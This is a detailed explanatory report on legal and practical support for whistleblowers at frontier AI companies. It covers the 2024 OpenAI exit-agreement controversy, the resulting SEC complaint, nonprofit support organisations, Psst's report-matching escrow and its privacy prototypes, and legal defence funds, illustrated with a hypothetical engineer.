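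Achiam's reading is a little unfair, since the letter says employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one exists. But it doesn't explain who decides whether a channel is adequate or has failed, and a company would be unlikely to leave that decision to the employee.

It is hard to find a company policy that changed because of the letter. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and mentioned an anonymous hotline it had opened in April. Anthropic, which had used similar non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, said in July that it had been removing them since 1 June, three days before the letter came out. The hotline and Anthropic's change both seem better explained by press coverage or existing plans. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns after the letter, in October 2024, but said it had long had the policy internally.

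The letter had more influence on lawmakers. AIWI reports that the expert group whose recommendations fed into California's SB 53 referred to the letter's demands. It was not the only influence, however. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, already contained whistleblower provisions, and Bullock and Arnold think the controversy over the exit papers helped persuade legislators. They also note that OpenAI's promises did not change the law, so another AI company could still have offered its staff the same agreement.

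### The complaint to the SEC

One or more OpenAI insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (KKC), represented them. Their identities are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them were also Lessig's clients. They filed in June 2024, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, and on 1 July Kohn wrote to the SEC's chair urging an investigation. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the newspaper a copy of the letter.

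KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's agreements:

- The ban on disparagement made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements secret even though the agreements themselves broke securities law.
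- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

With this approach, Kohn only had to show that the contracts discouraged people from talking to a regulator. This avoided the main weakness of a safety complaint, which would have required him to prove that an OpenAI model was dangerous and that making a dangerous model was illegal. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024), he says his firm brought the first successful SEC case against restrictive non-disclosure agreements in 2015.

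KKC asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell all past and current employees about their right to report. By then OpenAI had promised to drop the worst terms. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* points out that Kohn's letter sometimes called the agreements "prior NDAs", and it was unclear whether they still applied. The notice to employees might have been the most useful remedy, since it would have reached hundreds of people who were unsure what they could say.

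Kohn told the Post that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper couldn't establish whether an investigation had begun. AIWI knows of no public action by the SEC since then, but that doesn't prove the SEC ignored the complaint, because an investigation could have ended privately. KKC didn't say in its announcement whether or how it was paid. Kohn may have worked for a share of any reward from the SEC, or for free.

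Congress was quicker to react. Five senators wrote to Altman in July 2024. In August, Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had asked to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the company had let them. In May 2025, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Counsel seems to have made a real difference here by turning a controversy about unfair contracts into specific allegations that a senator could pursue.

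### The 2025 court brief

Lessig was still helping former OpenAI staff a year later. On 11 April 2025, he asked a federal court to accept a brief from 12 of them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which claimed that the company had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). The former employees filed as amici curiae, or friends of the court, a role that lets people who aren't parties to a case offer the judge information and arguments.

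All 12 gave their names. Four of them, including Kokotajlo, had also signed the June 2024 letter by name. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, added a three-page declaration in which he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about his role in the exit agreements. Those agreements would have forbidden this kind of statement. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution. But he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

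OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that it was only turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, the same structure Anthropic has. Less than two weeks later, former employees joined prominent academics in an open letter against the restructuring, Fortune reported. Unlike the open letter, the brief depended on a lawyer. Lessig enabled the former employees to take part in an existing case at a small fraction of the cost of suing OpenAI themselves.

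### Could they have paid for their own lawyers?

One commenter on the EA Forum post asked why anyone should give free legal help to former OpenAI staff, who had "the resources to coordinate and hire their own lawyers". The commenter added that law firms had probably already contacted the former staff.

This is right for a basic legal opinion. Another commenter guessed that a California employment lawyer would charge in the low thousands of dollars. At $3,000, an opinion would have cost less than 0.2% of the equity Kokotajlo was risking. But spending $200,000 on a lawsuit would have used up more than half of what his family had left, with the equity still in dispute.

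A law firm might have taken that lawsuit for a share of the winnings, because nearly $2 million was at stake. But once OpenAI backed down, there was no money left to win, and former employees mainly needed advice about what they could safely say.

Coordination was also harder than the commenter assumed, because people who had signed had to keep the agreement's existence secret. If 500 of them had each paid $3,000 for the same legal opinion, they would have spent $1.5 million, while one published analysis could have served them all.

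The reply on the forum argued that a free, public case against the contracts' enforceability would make former employees more willing to speak, or at least to ask a lawyer whether they could. The replier suspected that many of them would never question the agreement because they wanted a quiet life. This seems to me the stronger side of the exchange, because someone who can easily afford a lawyer may still not bother to consult one when most of the benefit of speaking goes to the public. Lessig met this need only in part, since he explained the wage argument in an interview but kept his detailed advice confidential, as a lawyer must.

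Barnes's experience suggests that even a very good public analysis would have had limits. She signed the agreement when she left and only later learned from a lawyer that it was unlikely to be enforceable. Yet she didn't recall financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She thought researchers held back mainly because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, the informal ways a company can make life harder for them or their colleagues, and a wish to remain neutral experts.

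## Whistleblower Aid, The Signals Network and other support organisations

Several former OpenAI employees reached Lessig through Kokotajlo. An insider without a contact like that can go to a support organisation, a nonprofit that helps people who have reported wrongdoing or are thinking about it. Whistleblower Aid and The Signals Network were both founded in 2017, and Psst began taking cases in 2025. They offer free legal advice and help with journalists, online security and mental health. The Signals Network can also arrange safe housing.

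All of them are small. Whistleblower Aid spent $2.14 million in 2024, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Values United*.

### From the first message to a lawyer

Suppose Ruth, the engineer who plans to refuse approval for a training run, contacts Psst over the weekend. According to AIWI's *Psst.org*, she should use her own device to open Psst's encrypted website, describe her concern and tick a box to ask for an immediate consultation. She should leave a Signal number or a Proton email address so that a lawyer can reply. She should not attach any documents, which also avoids the trade secret problem until she has had advice.

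Insiders can also contact Jennifer Gibson, one of Psst's founders, through an encrypted Hush Line page, *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*. The page warns that whistleblowers can lose legal protection in some US cases if they go to a journalist first.

Staff then decide whether the case fits. Psst accepts cases from people in technology and government, unless they involve classified information. It refers disputes that affect only one person's job, such as a denied promotion, to specialist lawyers. Whistleblower Aid looks for people in sensitive positions at large technology companies, in government and in national security. The Signals Network concentrates on people who have contributed to published reports of serious wrongdoing, but it also advises some who haven't decided whether to speak.

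All three describe their clients as whistleblowers, meaning people with something to disclose. If Ruth refused to approve the run and told nobody why, it isn't clear that any of them would take her case. The memo to her manager gives her a much stronger claim on their help.

Before giving detailed advice, the lawyer has to check for conflicts of interest. These could be common in AI because there are few frontier companies and few organisations that support their staff. For example, Ruth's manager might have contacted Psst a week earlier about pressure from his own boss. A lawyer usually can't advise both him and Ruth, the engineer who is about to accuse him of ignoring a danger, so Psst would have to refer one of them elsewhere.

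If Psst accepts Ruth, she and her lawyer should agree in writing on what the lawyer will do. The lawyer may work for Psst or for an outside firm. Ruth should also ask which other staff work under the lawyer's direction, since privilege may depend on it.

The rest of the help depends on the legal plan. If Ruth reports to the Attorney General anonymously, she may need only a therapist and advice on securing her phone. If she goes public, a media adviser can find a suitable reporter and prepare her for the interview, and she may need somewhere else to stay if she receives threats.

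### Whistleblower Aid

John Tye worked on internet freedom at the US State Department and spoke out in 2014 about the government's electronic surveillance, without leaking classified information. He told Washingtonian (2017) that he had been lucky because he was a lawyer, knew people at the American Civil Liberties Union and could afford the $13,000 he needed for legal representation. In September 2017 he and his lawyer, Mark Zaid, founded Whistleblower Aid to help other government officials.

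Whistleblower Aid, whose legal name is Values United, is a tax-exempt charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Tye wanted to distinguish it from WikiLeaks. "We help people blow the whistle without breaking the law," he said in Federal News Network's *New whistleblower non-profit looks to raise protections, lower barriers to legal resources*.

The organisation has since expanded well beyond government cases. About half of its cases now involve technology, according to AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid*. Its own staff provide legal, security, media and psychological support, but it gives clients no money. It charges no fees apart from a small share of any SEC reward. Its lawyers are licensed in Washington DC, Maryland, New York and Connecticut, so a client like Ruth would also need a California lawyer to sue her employer there.

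Whistleblower Aid's best-known client is Frances Haugen, who took tens of thousands of internal documents from Facebook, including research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. The organisation helped her release the documents in 2021, arranged congressional hearings and coordinated coverage with The Wall Street Journal and the television programme 60 Minutes. Haugen later founded Beyond the Screen, a nonprofit that tries to make social media platforms more accountable.

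In 2022 Whistleblower Aid represented Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, who said the company had neglected security and privacy. Whistleblower Aid and the law firm Katz Banks & Kumin submitted his disclosures to the SEC, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and committees of Congress. Zatko later worked for the US government's cybersecurity agency.

These cases show that the organisation can handle a complicated disclosure against a powerful company. But Facebook and Twitter were publicly traded, so Haugen and Zatko could argue that their employers had misled investors. The SEC could examine that claim without deciding whether Instagram was harmful. An insider at a private AI developer has a weaker argument because the company has fewer investors. An Anthropic insider's argument would be stronger if the company were publicly traded.

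Donations made up 98% of Whistleblower Aid's income in 2024. Its donors are hard to trace. LittleSis, an open database on influential people and organisations, lists the Democracy Fund under donations but gives no amount. Income from services, which would probably include any share of an SEC reward, was only $28,014 that year. It spent about $1 million on salaries, nearly half of all spending, and its chief executive, Libby Liu, earned $246,034. ProPublica has no client numbers, so it isn't possible to work out what a case costs.

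| Year | Income | Spending | Assets minus debts at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.19 million | $2.29 million | -$1.15 million |
| 2022 | $3.72 million | $2.05 million | $0.51 million |
| 2023 | $1.26 million | $1.89 million | -$0.12 million |
| 2024 | $1.36 million | $2.14 million | -$0.52 million |

Whistleblower Aid's income fell by two thirds after 2022, and it ended 2024 owing more than it owned. This is less alarming because it also owed over $1 million more than it owned at the end of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and kept operating. Still, a retaliation case can last for years, so an insider could reasonably ask who would take over theirs if donations fell again.

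### The Signals Network

The Signals Network is also a 501(c)(3) charity, founded in 2017 by journalists, whistleblowers and lawyers. It works closely with reporters, who can publish a source's story but often can't find the source a lawyer or a safe place to live. Its *Impact Report 2025* (2026) says people from the United States, Europe, Africa, Asia and the Middle East asked the network for help in 2025.

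Demand for The Signals Network's help has grown much faster than the number of people it supports. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from its *289% increase in 2025!* (2025).

| Year | Requests | People supported | Supported as a share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 102 | 45 | 44% |
| 2024 | 151 | 40 | 26% |
| 2025 | 556 | 79 | 14% |

The shares are only a rough guide to an insider's chances, because some of the people the organisation supported may have first asked in an earlier year, and some requests may have had nothing to do with whistleblowing. But the organisation had supported 56 people by the middle of 2025 and, if the counts are comparable, only 23 more in the second half of the year, when another 307 requests came in. The Signals Network's *Big numbers. Bigger stakes* (2026) reports 220 more requests in the first three months of 2026.

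In April 2025 The Signals Network's fund for clients' needs was nearly empty, and the organisation considered cutting its services until donors responded to an appeal. ProPublica's *The Signals Network Inc* shows that it took in $730,000 and spent $973,000 in the year to June 2025. It budgeted $738,000 for the following year, about a quarter less than it had spent.

Of that budget, $434,000 was for staff, $146,000 for consultants and $105,000 for the whistleblower protection programme. The $105,000 works out to about $1,300 for each of the 79 people supported in 2025. This understates the help, since much of it consists of staff time and free legal work. Even so, the organisation could not come close to replacing an AI researcher's salary, let alone $600,000 in unvested shares.

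The organisation had four employees in June 2023, according to Intellispect, which compiles data from tax filings. It expanded its legal team in 2025. Its executive director, Delphine Halgand-Mishra, earned $72,733 in the year to June 2025. The board includes Tyler Shultz, who helped expose fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos.

Its funders include the MacArthur Foundation, the Knight Foundation, The New York Times and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. An AI insider might worry that the newspaper or the campaign group among them would like to know about the case, and should ask whether the lawyer's duty of confidentiality also binds the organisation's other staff.

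The Signals Network supported 79 people in 2025, and 78 of them remained anonymous, so outsiders cannot check most of its work. The exception was Victoria Flores, a former commander at a California sheriff's office, who sued over retaliation after raising concerns about inmate deaths. An outside lawyer, Paul Hoffman, handled her lawsuit.

The best-known technology case linked to The Signals Network is that of Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive who gave journalists the internal documents known as the Uber Files in 2022. AIWI credits his case to The Signals Network, Psst and LASST without specifying which of them helped. Psst didn't exist in 2022 and LASST is a legal nonprofit that focuses on AI safety, so The Signals Network is the most likely. The attribution is loose, however, and AIWI also credits the same group with supporting Zatko, who was a client of Whistleblower Aid.

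AIWI gives no details of the help MacGann received, so his case is poor evidence of what The Signals Network can do for a technology insider. He has since become a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and joined Psst's board.

### Psst

Two of Psst's three founders came from The Signals Network. Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer, had run its whistleblower protection programme, and Rebecca Petras had run its operations. The third, Amber Scorah, had helped to found Lioness, which helps people publish their accounts of wrongdoing.

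Gibson explained the idea behind Psst in CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025). Three whistleblowers at Meta each knew part of a story about how the company moderated posts on the war in Gaza. They worked separately with different journalists or, in one case, a civil society group, and the story never came out. Psst therefore built an encrypted "safe" that can match people with related concerns. It started accepting submissions on 20 January 2025.

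Psst had five employees in August 2025, according to Jones. By mid-2026, Psst's *About Us* listed Gibson as executive director, Scorah, a staff attorney, a community manager and a law student on a summer fellowship. Its legal team is very small, although outside lawyers also take its cases. Gibson is licensed in California, which could make Psst more convenient than Whistleblower Aid for someone like Ruth.

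Psst's founders raised their first money from a charity called the Silicon Valley Community Fund and from individual donors they declined to name. Jones reports that a private tech foundation also supports it. The total is not public. Because much technology money comes from the same few companies, an insider could ask whether any major donor has a financial interest in her employer.

AIWI's *Psst* lists legal, security and media help from Psst's own staff, and technical and psychological help through its network. Psst also has a small defence fund, but it doesn't focus on supporting people after their case has ended. That could be a serious gap for someone still looking for work a year later.

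Psst appeals to AI staff mainly because it accepts concerns about conduct that may be legal. AIWI says this describes almost everything in AI because so little of it is regulated. That is less true now that SB 53 is in force, but many dangerous practices are still legal. If Ruth's lawyer concludes that the training run is lawful, Psst looks like a better fit than an organisation that requires suspected law-breaking.

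Psst has already helped with one case connected to AI. Holly Alpine, a former Microsoft employee, revealed the scale of the company's contracts to provide oil companies with AI to increase fossil fuel extraction. The Atlantic published the story. But Alpine's concern was how customers used the technology, so Psst did not have to show that a model itself was dangerous.

### Help for frontier AI staff

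Whistleblower Aid, The Signals Network and Psst appear to have publicly represented few people, if any, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. The best-documented outside help still comes from Lessig and from Kohn's private law firm.

Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) covers a recent case but mentions no support organisation. The engineer, Devin Kim, says xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, and he sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026. He alleges that his supervisor dismissed him just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety.

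In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after they had contact with an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but the researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives publicly supported them, writing to Altman to ask him to promise not to fire people who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

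The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon would testify to the City Council in October, and that Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, were also expected. The article doesn't mention any organisation helping Coxon. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited him and was sponsoring a bill to give whistleblowers part of the fines AI companies pay after a reported violation. If it passes, contingency lawyers would have more reason to take such cases, and nonprofits might have to support fewer of them.

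The organisations may still have helped many frontier AI staff privately. News stories often leave out who advised someone, and an insider who wants to keep her job has good reason to stay anonymous. But without a public case, Ruth can't judge how well they would explain to a regulator or jury an unfinished test for evading control.

The later careers of people in these cases are somewhat encouraging. Haugen started a nonprofit, MacGann went to Harvard, and Kim became president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety the week before he sued. But these jobs probably don't come with the equity that a frontier company offers. There are also few of them, and they tend to go to people who are already well known. An engineer who reports something anonymously and then loses her job would have no public reputation to help her get one of these jobs.

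### How AIWI directs insiders to help

AIWI helps insiders choose between these organisations. Its online Contact Hub describes each one's specialism, fees and legal reach, and whether it accepts anonymous enquiries. A separate page compares The Signals Network, Psst and LASST, the three that can help pay an insider's costs. AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service whose technical experts can work with the organisations on AI cases. Ruth's lawyer could ask one of these experts to assess her concern.

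AIWI generally recommends contacting one organisation first. This limits how many people know about the case, and the organisation can bring in others with the insider's consent. For example, LASST might pay for a lawyer while another organisation pays for therapy. Someone who already has a lawyer should let the lawyer contact the organisation. In urgent cases, AIWI accepts contacting several organisations at once, as long as each knows about the others. Ruth has only a weekend, so contacting several would be sensible for her.

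The directory is a good place to start but isn't always reliable. AIWI describes the organisations on its funding page as vetted but doesn't give its criteria there. Its profile of Whistleblower Aid lists cases with "no clear law-breaking" among those the organisation takes, then excludes cases with "no suspected law-breaking". Both could be true if suspicion is enough, but someone reporting a lawful danger would still be unsure whether to apply. AIWI also gives Psst's region as the US and UK on one page and as global on another. An insider should confirm such details before relying on them.

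| Organisation | Main help | Region | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Aid | Legal, security, media and psychological support | US, with partner lawyers abroad | No money for clients; no California licence listed; may not take lawful dangers |
| The Signals Network | Legal and psychological support, security, housing, some costs | Global | Supported 79 people in 2025, against 556 requests |
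| Psst | Legal, security and media support, matching of reports, small fund | US and UK, possibly wider | Very small staff; no classified information; little support after a case ends |
| LASST | Legal advice and grants for legal costs | US | AI safety cases only; no money for living costs, security or therapy |
| AIWI | Referrals and access to technical experts | US, Europe and international | Some entries are inconsistent |

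## How Psst holds reports until several insiders match

Several people at an AI company may know about the same danger, and each may keep quiet, hoping a colleague will speak first. Lawyers who help whistleblowers call this the first-mover problem. GIJN reports that even Mark MacGann, who leaked the Uber Files, waited many months for other worried colleagues to step forward. Psst tries to solve this with its "safe", a website that can store an insider's report until someone else deposits a similar one.

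Waiting is often sensible. An employer can dismiss one person as a troublemaker more easily than five, and the first person to speak can't know whether anyone will back them up. That person may also doubt their own judgement. If Ruth learned that two colleagues were worried about the same unfinished test, she would be more confident that she hadn't misunderstood the plan. But if all three wait to hear from the others, none of them will learn that they share the same worry.

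### Information escrow

In an information escrow, a third party holds a message and passes it on only under conditions agreed in advance. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed using one for complaints of sexual harassment at universities. A student would deposit a complaint about a professor, and the escrow would forward it only if another student complained about the same person. Neither student would know who had deposited first. Unless the two had colluded, investigators could also rule out copying, because the second student would not have known about the first complaint.

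Ayres and Unkovic tested the idea with a simulation of professors who had each harassed between one and four students. They asked professors and students informally for plausible numbers, then assumed that 10% of victims would complain directly and that 15% of those who would otherwise stay silent would use the escrow. With the escrow, the chance that a harasser faced an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%, but about 74% of the deposited complaints went unmatched. When the escrow required three complaints instead of two, 97.1% went unmatched.

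The escrow could also do harm. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70% of victims would complain directly, adding an escrow slightly reduced the chance of an investigation, because some of them deposited a report and waited instead. An escrow is therefore most useful where almost everyone would otherwise stay silent. This is probably the case at AI companies, although nobody has measured how many insiders stay silent.

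Psst loosely modelled its safe on Callisto Vault, an encrypted tool for college students reporting sexual assault. Callisto compares unique identifiers of the attacker, which makes it fairly easy to match reports about the same person. Psst has to compare descriptions of a problem, which is harder. Ruth might label her concern "AI safety", while a colleague who knows what the company told investors about the same test might label it "fraud".

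### What happens to a deposit today

After a reminder not to use a work device or network, Ruth describes her concern and chooses one of three options, which Psst explains on its deposit page:

- Psst keeps the report encrypted and contacts her only if it matches another.
- The report goes to Psst's lawyers immediately.
- She saves a dated record that nobody else sees, in case she wants to act later.

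GIJN reported that the private record wasn't yet available when it covered Psst's first year, but the deposit page now offers it.

If Ruth chooses to wait for a match, she can tag her report with her employer, her department and the type of concern. Psst's lawyers compare the tags by hand. When two reports seem to match, a lawyer decrypts both to check and then contacts each person to discuss the legal options. Psst doesn't tell either of them who the other is or what they wrote unless they agree to share it.

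Ruth can still decide to do nothing at that point. Ayres and Unkovic preferred a system that would automatically forward matching complaints to the authorities, so that nobody could back out and leave the other person alone. Psst's approach probably attracts more deposits, because making one commits people to less. But the first-mover problem can return after a match if two colleagues each wait for the other to commit.

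Few people have tried the matching so far. Jennifer Gibson, Psst's co-founder, told GIJN that the organisation received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 through a test version of the safe. The system had found at least one match. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, and for them the safe works mainly as a secure way to reach one. One of them was Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp who later sued Meta over alleged security flaws. Psst found him an employment lawyer at no cost to him.

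### Proving employment without giving a name

A lawyer needs some evidence that an anonymous depositor works at the company. Psst's profile on the Whistleblowing International Network website says that Psst vets deposits for authenticity, but doesn't explain how. In 2025, Psst worked with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab on ways to check a depositor's employment without learning much else about them. Nora Trapp, a senior engineer at the lab, describes three prototypes.

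One way to check that a user is an insider is through the office network. Large companies often own recognisable blocks of internet addresses, so a server can tell when a visitor is connecting from a company's network. The company can normally see that an employee is visiting Psst. The prototype hides this with domain fronting, in which the connection appears to go to an ordinary website but contains an encrypted instruction that redirects the traffic to Psst. The server then issues a signed token as evidence that "this anonymous user was recently seen inside Corporation X's network".

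This wouldn't work for small companies without their own address blocks, and a visitor on the office network could also get a token. Ruth would also have to contact Psst from a work network, which Psst currently tells her not to do. Domain fronting hides the destination from the network but not from monitoring software on her laptop, so she would at least need to use a personal phone.

Another prototype relies on a site such as LinkedIn that has already verified the insider's work email address. A browser extension proves cryptographically that LinkedIn lists a verified address at the company, without revealing the insider's name or the rest of the address. Former employees can also use it if they verified the address before they left.

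In the third prototype, the tool generates a random grocery list, and Ruth emails it from her work account to her personal one. Her company's mail server automatically adds a cryptographic signature, a standard measure against spam and forged email. Ruth downloads the message and uploads it to the tool, which checks the signature and the list. The signature shows that the email came from the company, and the list shows that Ruth didn't upload a message someone had sent her.

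To her employer, the email looks like a reminder to buy milk. But it carries Ruth's full work address, so she has to trust whoever runs the checking server not to keep that address. Her employer also has a copy of the email and could search for strange grocery lists if it knew about the trick. Trapp notes that other kinds of message would also work, which would make such a search harder.

### Matching without a human reader

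The lab also built a prototype called the Rendezvous Protocol, which would replace the lawyers' manual search. Ruth's device would encrypt her report so that only Psst's private key could open it. The device would then split the encrypted report into pieces and send them to servers run by different organisations. When enough reports arrived with the same company and subject tags, each server would send its pieces to Psst, which could reassemble and decrypt the reports.

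The splitting uses a form of threshold cryptography inspired by a technique called secret sharing. In a simple example, the secret is the number 7, the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. One server holds the point (1, 10), a second holds (2, 13) and a third holds (3, 16). Any two of these points are enough to draw the line and find the 7. A single point reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. If one server fails or withholds its point, the other two can still recover the secret.

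The number of servers needed to rebuild a report is separate from the number of matching reports needed to release it. Psst could require two or more matching reports, but two seems the better choice, given how many deposits went unmatched when Ayres and Unkovic raised their threshold to three.

The Applied Social Media Lab also explored secure hardware that runs the matching inside a sealed part of a processor, which even the machine's owner can't inspect. A depositor's device can check which program is running there before sending anything. The depositor still has to trust the manufacturer, and Trapp acknowledges that some manufacturers have a history of security flaws. The lab suggests combining this hardware with the divided servers, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose everything.

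Psst has not announced that any of this is in use. In mid-2026 it was advertising a contract of about three months for an engineer to build the next version of its safe, which would have secure hardware and better proof of employment. Its page about the safe still lists automatic pattern recognition under "upcoming versions".

### Who can read a deposit early

When the safe opened in January 2025, TIME reported that a lawyer had access to the decryption key. Trapp writes that not even Psst's team can decrypt a report prematurely, but that claim is about the Rendezvous Protocol, a different system from the safe that insiders could use.

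In the current safe, end-to-end encryption is meant to hide a report from whoever runs the server, but Psst's lawyers can open it. They are supposed to leave a report closed until its tags match another's, and an insider has to trust them to do so. They can read the tags even before there is a match. If Ruth's department has six people, her tags alone reveal quite a lot. Gibson told TIME she wanted to change the system so that even she couldn't see a report until it had a match.

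The Rendezvous Protocol would bring Psst much closer to that goal, but it would still depend on the servers being independent of Psst. If Psst controlled enough of them, it could collect the pieces and use its own key to open a report early, so an insider would want to know who runs the servers.

### The chance of a match

Suppose n people know about a problem, and each deposits a report independently with probability p. A depositor fails to find a match only if none of the others deposits a report, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(n − 1). Her chance of a match is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1). If p is 20%, that chance is 59% when five people know about the problem and 99% when twenty do.

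The public can learn of a problem only if at least two people deposit reports, which is less likely. The last column of the table shows the chance that at least two do.

| People who know | Depositor's chance of a match, p = 5% | Depositor's chance of a match, p = 20% | Chance that at least two people deposit, p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 10% | 36% | 10% |
| 5 | 19% | 59% | 26% |
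| 10 | 37% | 87% | 62% |
| 20 | 62% | 99% | 93% |

With five people, the escrow produces a match only about a quarter of the time. They would be about as likely to produce at least one report if each had a 6% chance of going directly to a lawyer or regulator. So, in a group this small, the escrow makes a report more likely only if it attracts more than three times as many people as would have reported alone.

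Insiders on small, secret teams are the least likely to get a match, and AI companies often restrict their most sensitive work to such teams. If Ruth and three colleagues know about the unfinished test, her chance of a match is 49% when p is 20%, and 14% when p is 5%. A p of 5% seems more realistic for now, given that the safe received only 55 submissions from the whole technology industry and government in its first year. Mismatched tags would reduce her chance further. If only half of her colleagues' reports carried tags that matched hers, it would have the same effect as halving p.

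The calculation also assumes that colleagues decide independently, which is doubtful. A frightening test result could prompt several people to deposit in the same week, while a hunt for leakers could scare off the whole team. Suppose that half the time each person has a 40% chance of depositing, and the other half nobody dares to. The average is still 20%. For a group of five, the chance that at least two people deposit rises from 26% to 33%. For a group of twenty, it falls from 93% to 50%, because half the time nobody deposits, however large the group is.

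Colleagues who talk to each other may also leave it to one person to deposit a report. That person would then never get a match, even though the whole team agrees with her.

### Where the safe could fail

A company that suspects a leak could ask a court for the key and the stored reports. Psst's main defence is attorney-client privilege. Anyone who asks to be contacted, either immediately or after a match, confirms that they want legal advice, and Psst says this makes the deposit privileged. Psst doesn't make the same claim about the private record on its deposit page. Ruth could still argue that she made the record to show it to a lawyer, but her position would be weaker. Privilege also wouldn't stop a hacker or a government that ignores the law. Under the Rendezvous Protocol, Psst's key would be useless without the pieces of the report, so a company would also have to get those from several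 server operators.

The browser is another weak point. Each time Ruth opens the safe, the website sends her browser the code that encrypts her report. An attacker who took over the server could send altered code that copied the report before encrypting it. Psst built the safe on Hush Line, an open-source tip line. Micah Lee, a Hush Line engineer, told TIME that the safe involved "some security and usability tradeoffs". Psst recommends the Tor browser for greater anonymity, and follow-up conversations move to an app such as Signal. According to AIWI, Psst also refuses large dumps of documents, which limits what a thief could steal.

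False deposits are harder to prevent. Trapp says outsiders rarely pose as insiders, and lawyers or journalists would filter out their reports later. But a manager who wanted to know whether anyone had complained about the training run could deposit a fake concern about it, and would pass every employment check because he works there. If a lawyer then called him about a match, he would know that someone else had reported, even if the lawyer never mentioned Ruth. In a team of four, he could probably guess who it was.

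Ayres and Unkovic worried about this kind of fishing. They suggested barring depositors from withdrawing a report for a year or two, and letting the escrow reject reports that seemed to be in bad faith. The current safe has some protection because a lawyer reads both reports before contacting anyone, and could speak first to the person who seems more credible. An automatic system would lose part of that protection if a fake report could unlock a real one before any human had read either.

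Ruth's manager wants to start training on Monday, so waiting for a match would be a mistake. Asking Psst for a lawyer on Saturday might also be too slow. Psst aims to reply within three business days, so she might not hear back until Wednesday. Ruth should instead use the Signal number that, according to GIJN, Psst provides for urgent support.

An insider who waits for a match could also lose a reward to a colleague who goes straight to court, because under the False Claims Act only the first person to file a claim can pursue it. A legal deadline could pass while the report sits in the safe. Ayres and Unkovic recommended warning depositors before such deadlines and letting them turn a waiting report into a direct complaint at any time. Psst lets people change their minds after depositing, according to CJR, but they have to track deadlines themselves unless they have already spoken to a lawyer.

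Finding a match may not protect a small group either. Gibson told TIME that the former Microsoft employees who revealed the company's work for oil companies were safer together because Microsoft couldn't immediately tell who had supplied the information. That works when many people had access to the information. If Ruth and one colleague disclose something that only four people knew, the company has four suspects, and details from the two reports may narrow the list further. Psst doesn't oblige anyone to disclose anything after a match, and its lawyers can help Ruth and her colleague remove identifying details or advise them to wait until more people know.

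## Legal defence funds: what they cover and how far the money goes

If the company fires or sues Ruth, she may need a legal defence fund, which is money set aside for the legal costs, and sometimes other costs, of people who report or object. AIWI lists three organisations that offer AI insiders grants for these costs: LASST, Psst and The Signals Network. A grant might pay a whole legal bill, but it would cover very little of what a senior researcher could lose.

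### How a fund decides

According to The Signals Network's *Whistleblower Protection Fund* page, an insider can apply herself, or a lawyer or journalist can apply with her permission. The fund's form, *TSN Whistleblower Protection Fund Application* (2024), asks how much she needs, what for and by when. It also asks whether she has suffered retaliation, whether she could pay the cost herself and which other donors she has approached.

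Staff led by the legal director make a first assessment, based partly on how much the case matters to the public. If they and the executive director support the application, it goes to three members of the organisation's two boards, who decide at their own discretion. A successful applicant signs a form setting out the grant's conditions and agrees with staff how to send the money for the approved use.

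AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)* says this takes one or two days. The fund itself only asks applicants to understand that it "will take time", so Ruth shouldn't count on having money by Monday.

Ruth might not qualify for the fund yet. It is for people who have publicly disclosed wrongdoing or are in the process of doing so, and disclosures to the media or a government body count. The form mentions internal reports as one way of blowing the whistle, but Ruth's memo to her manager probably wouldn't be enough by itself. Refusing to approve the run certainly wouldn't be enough, but a report to California's Attorney General probably would.

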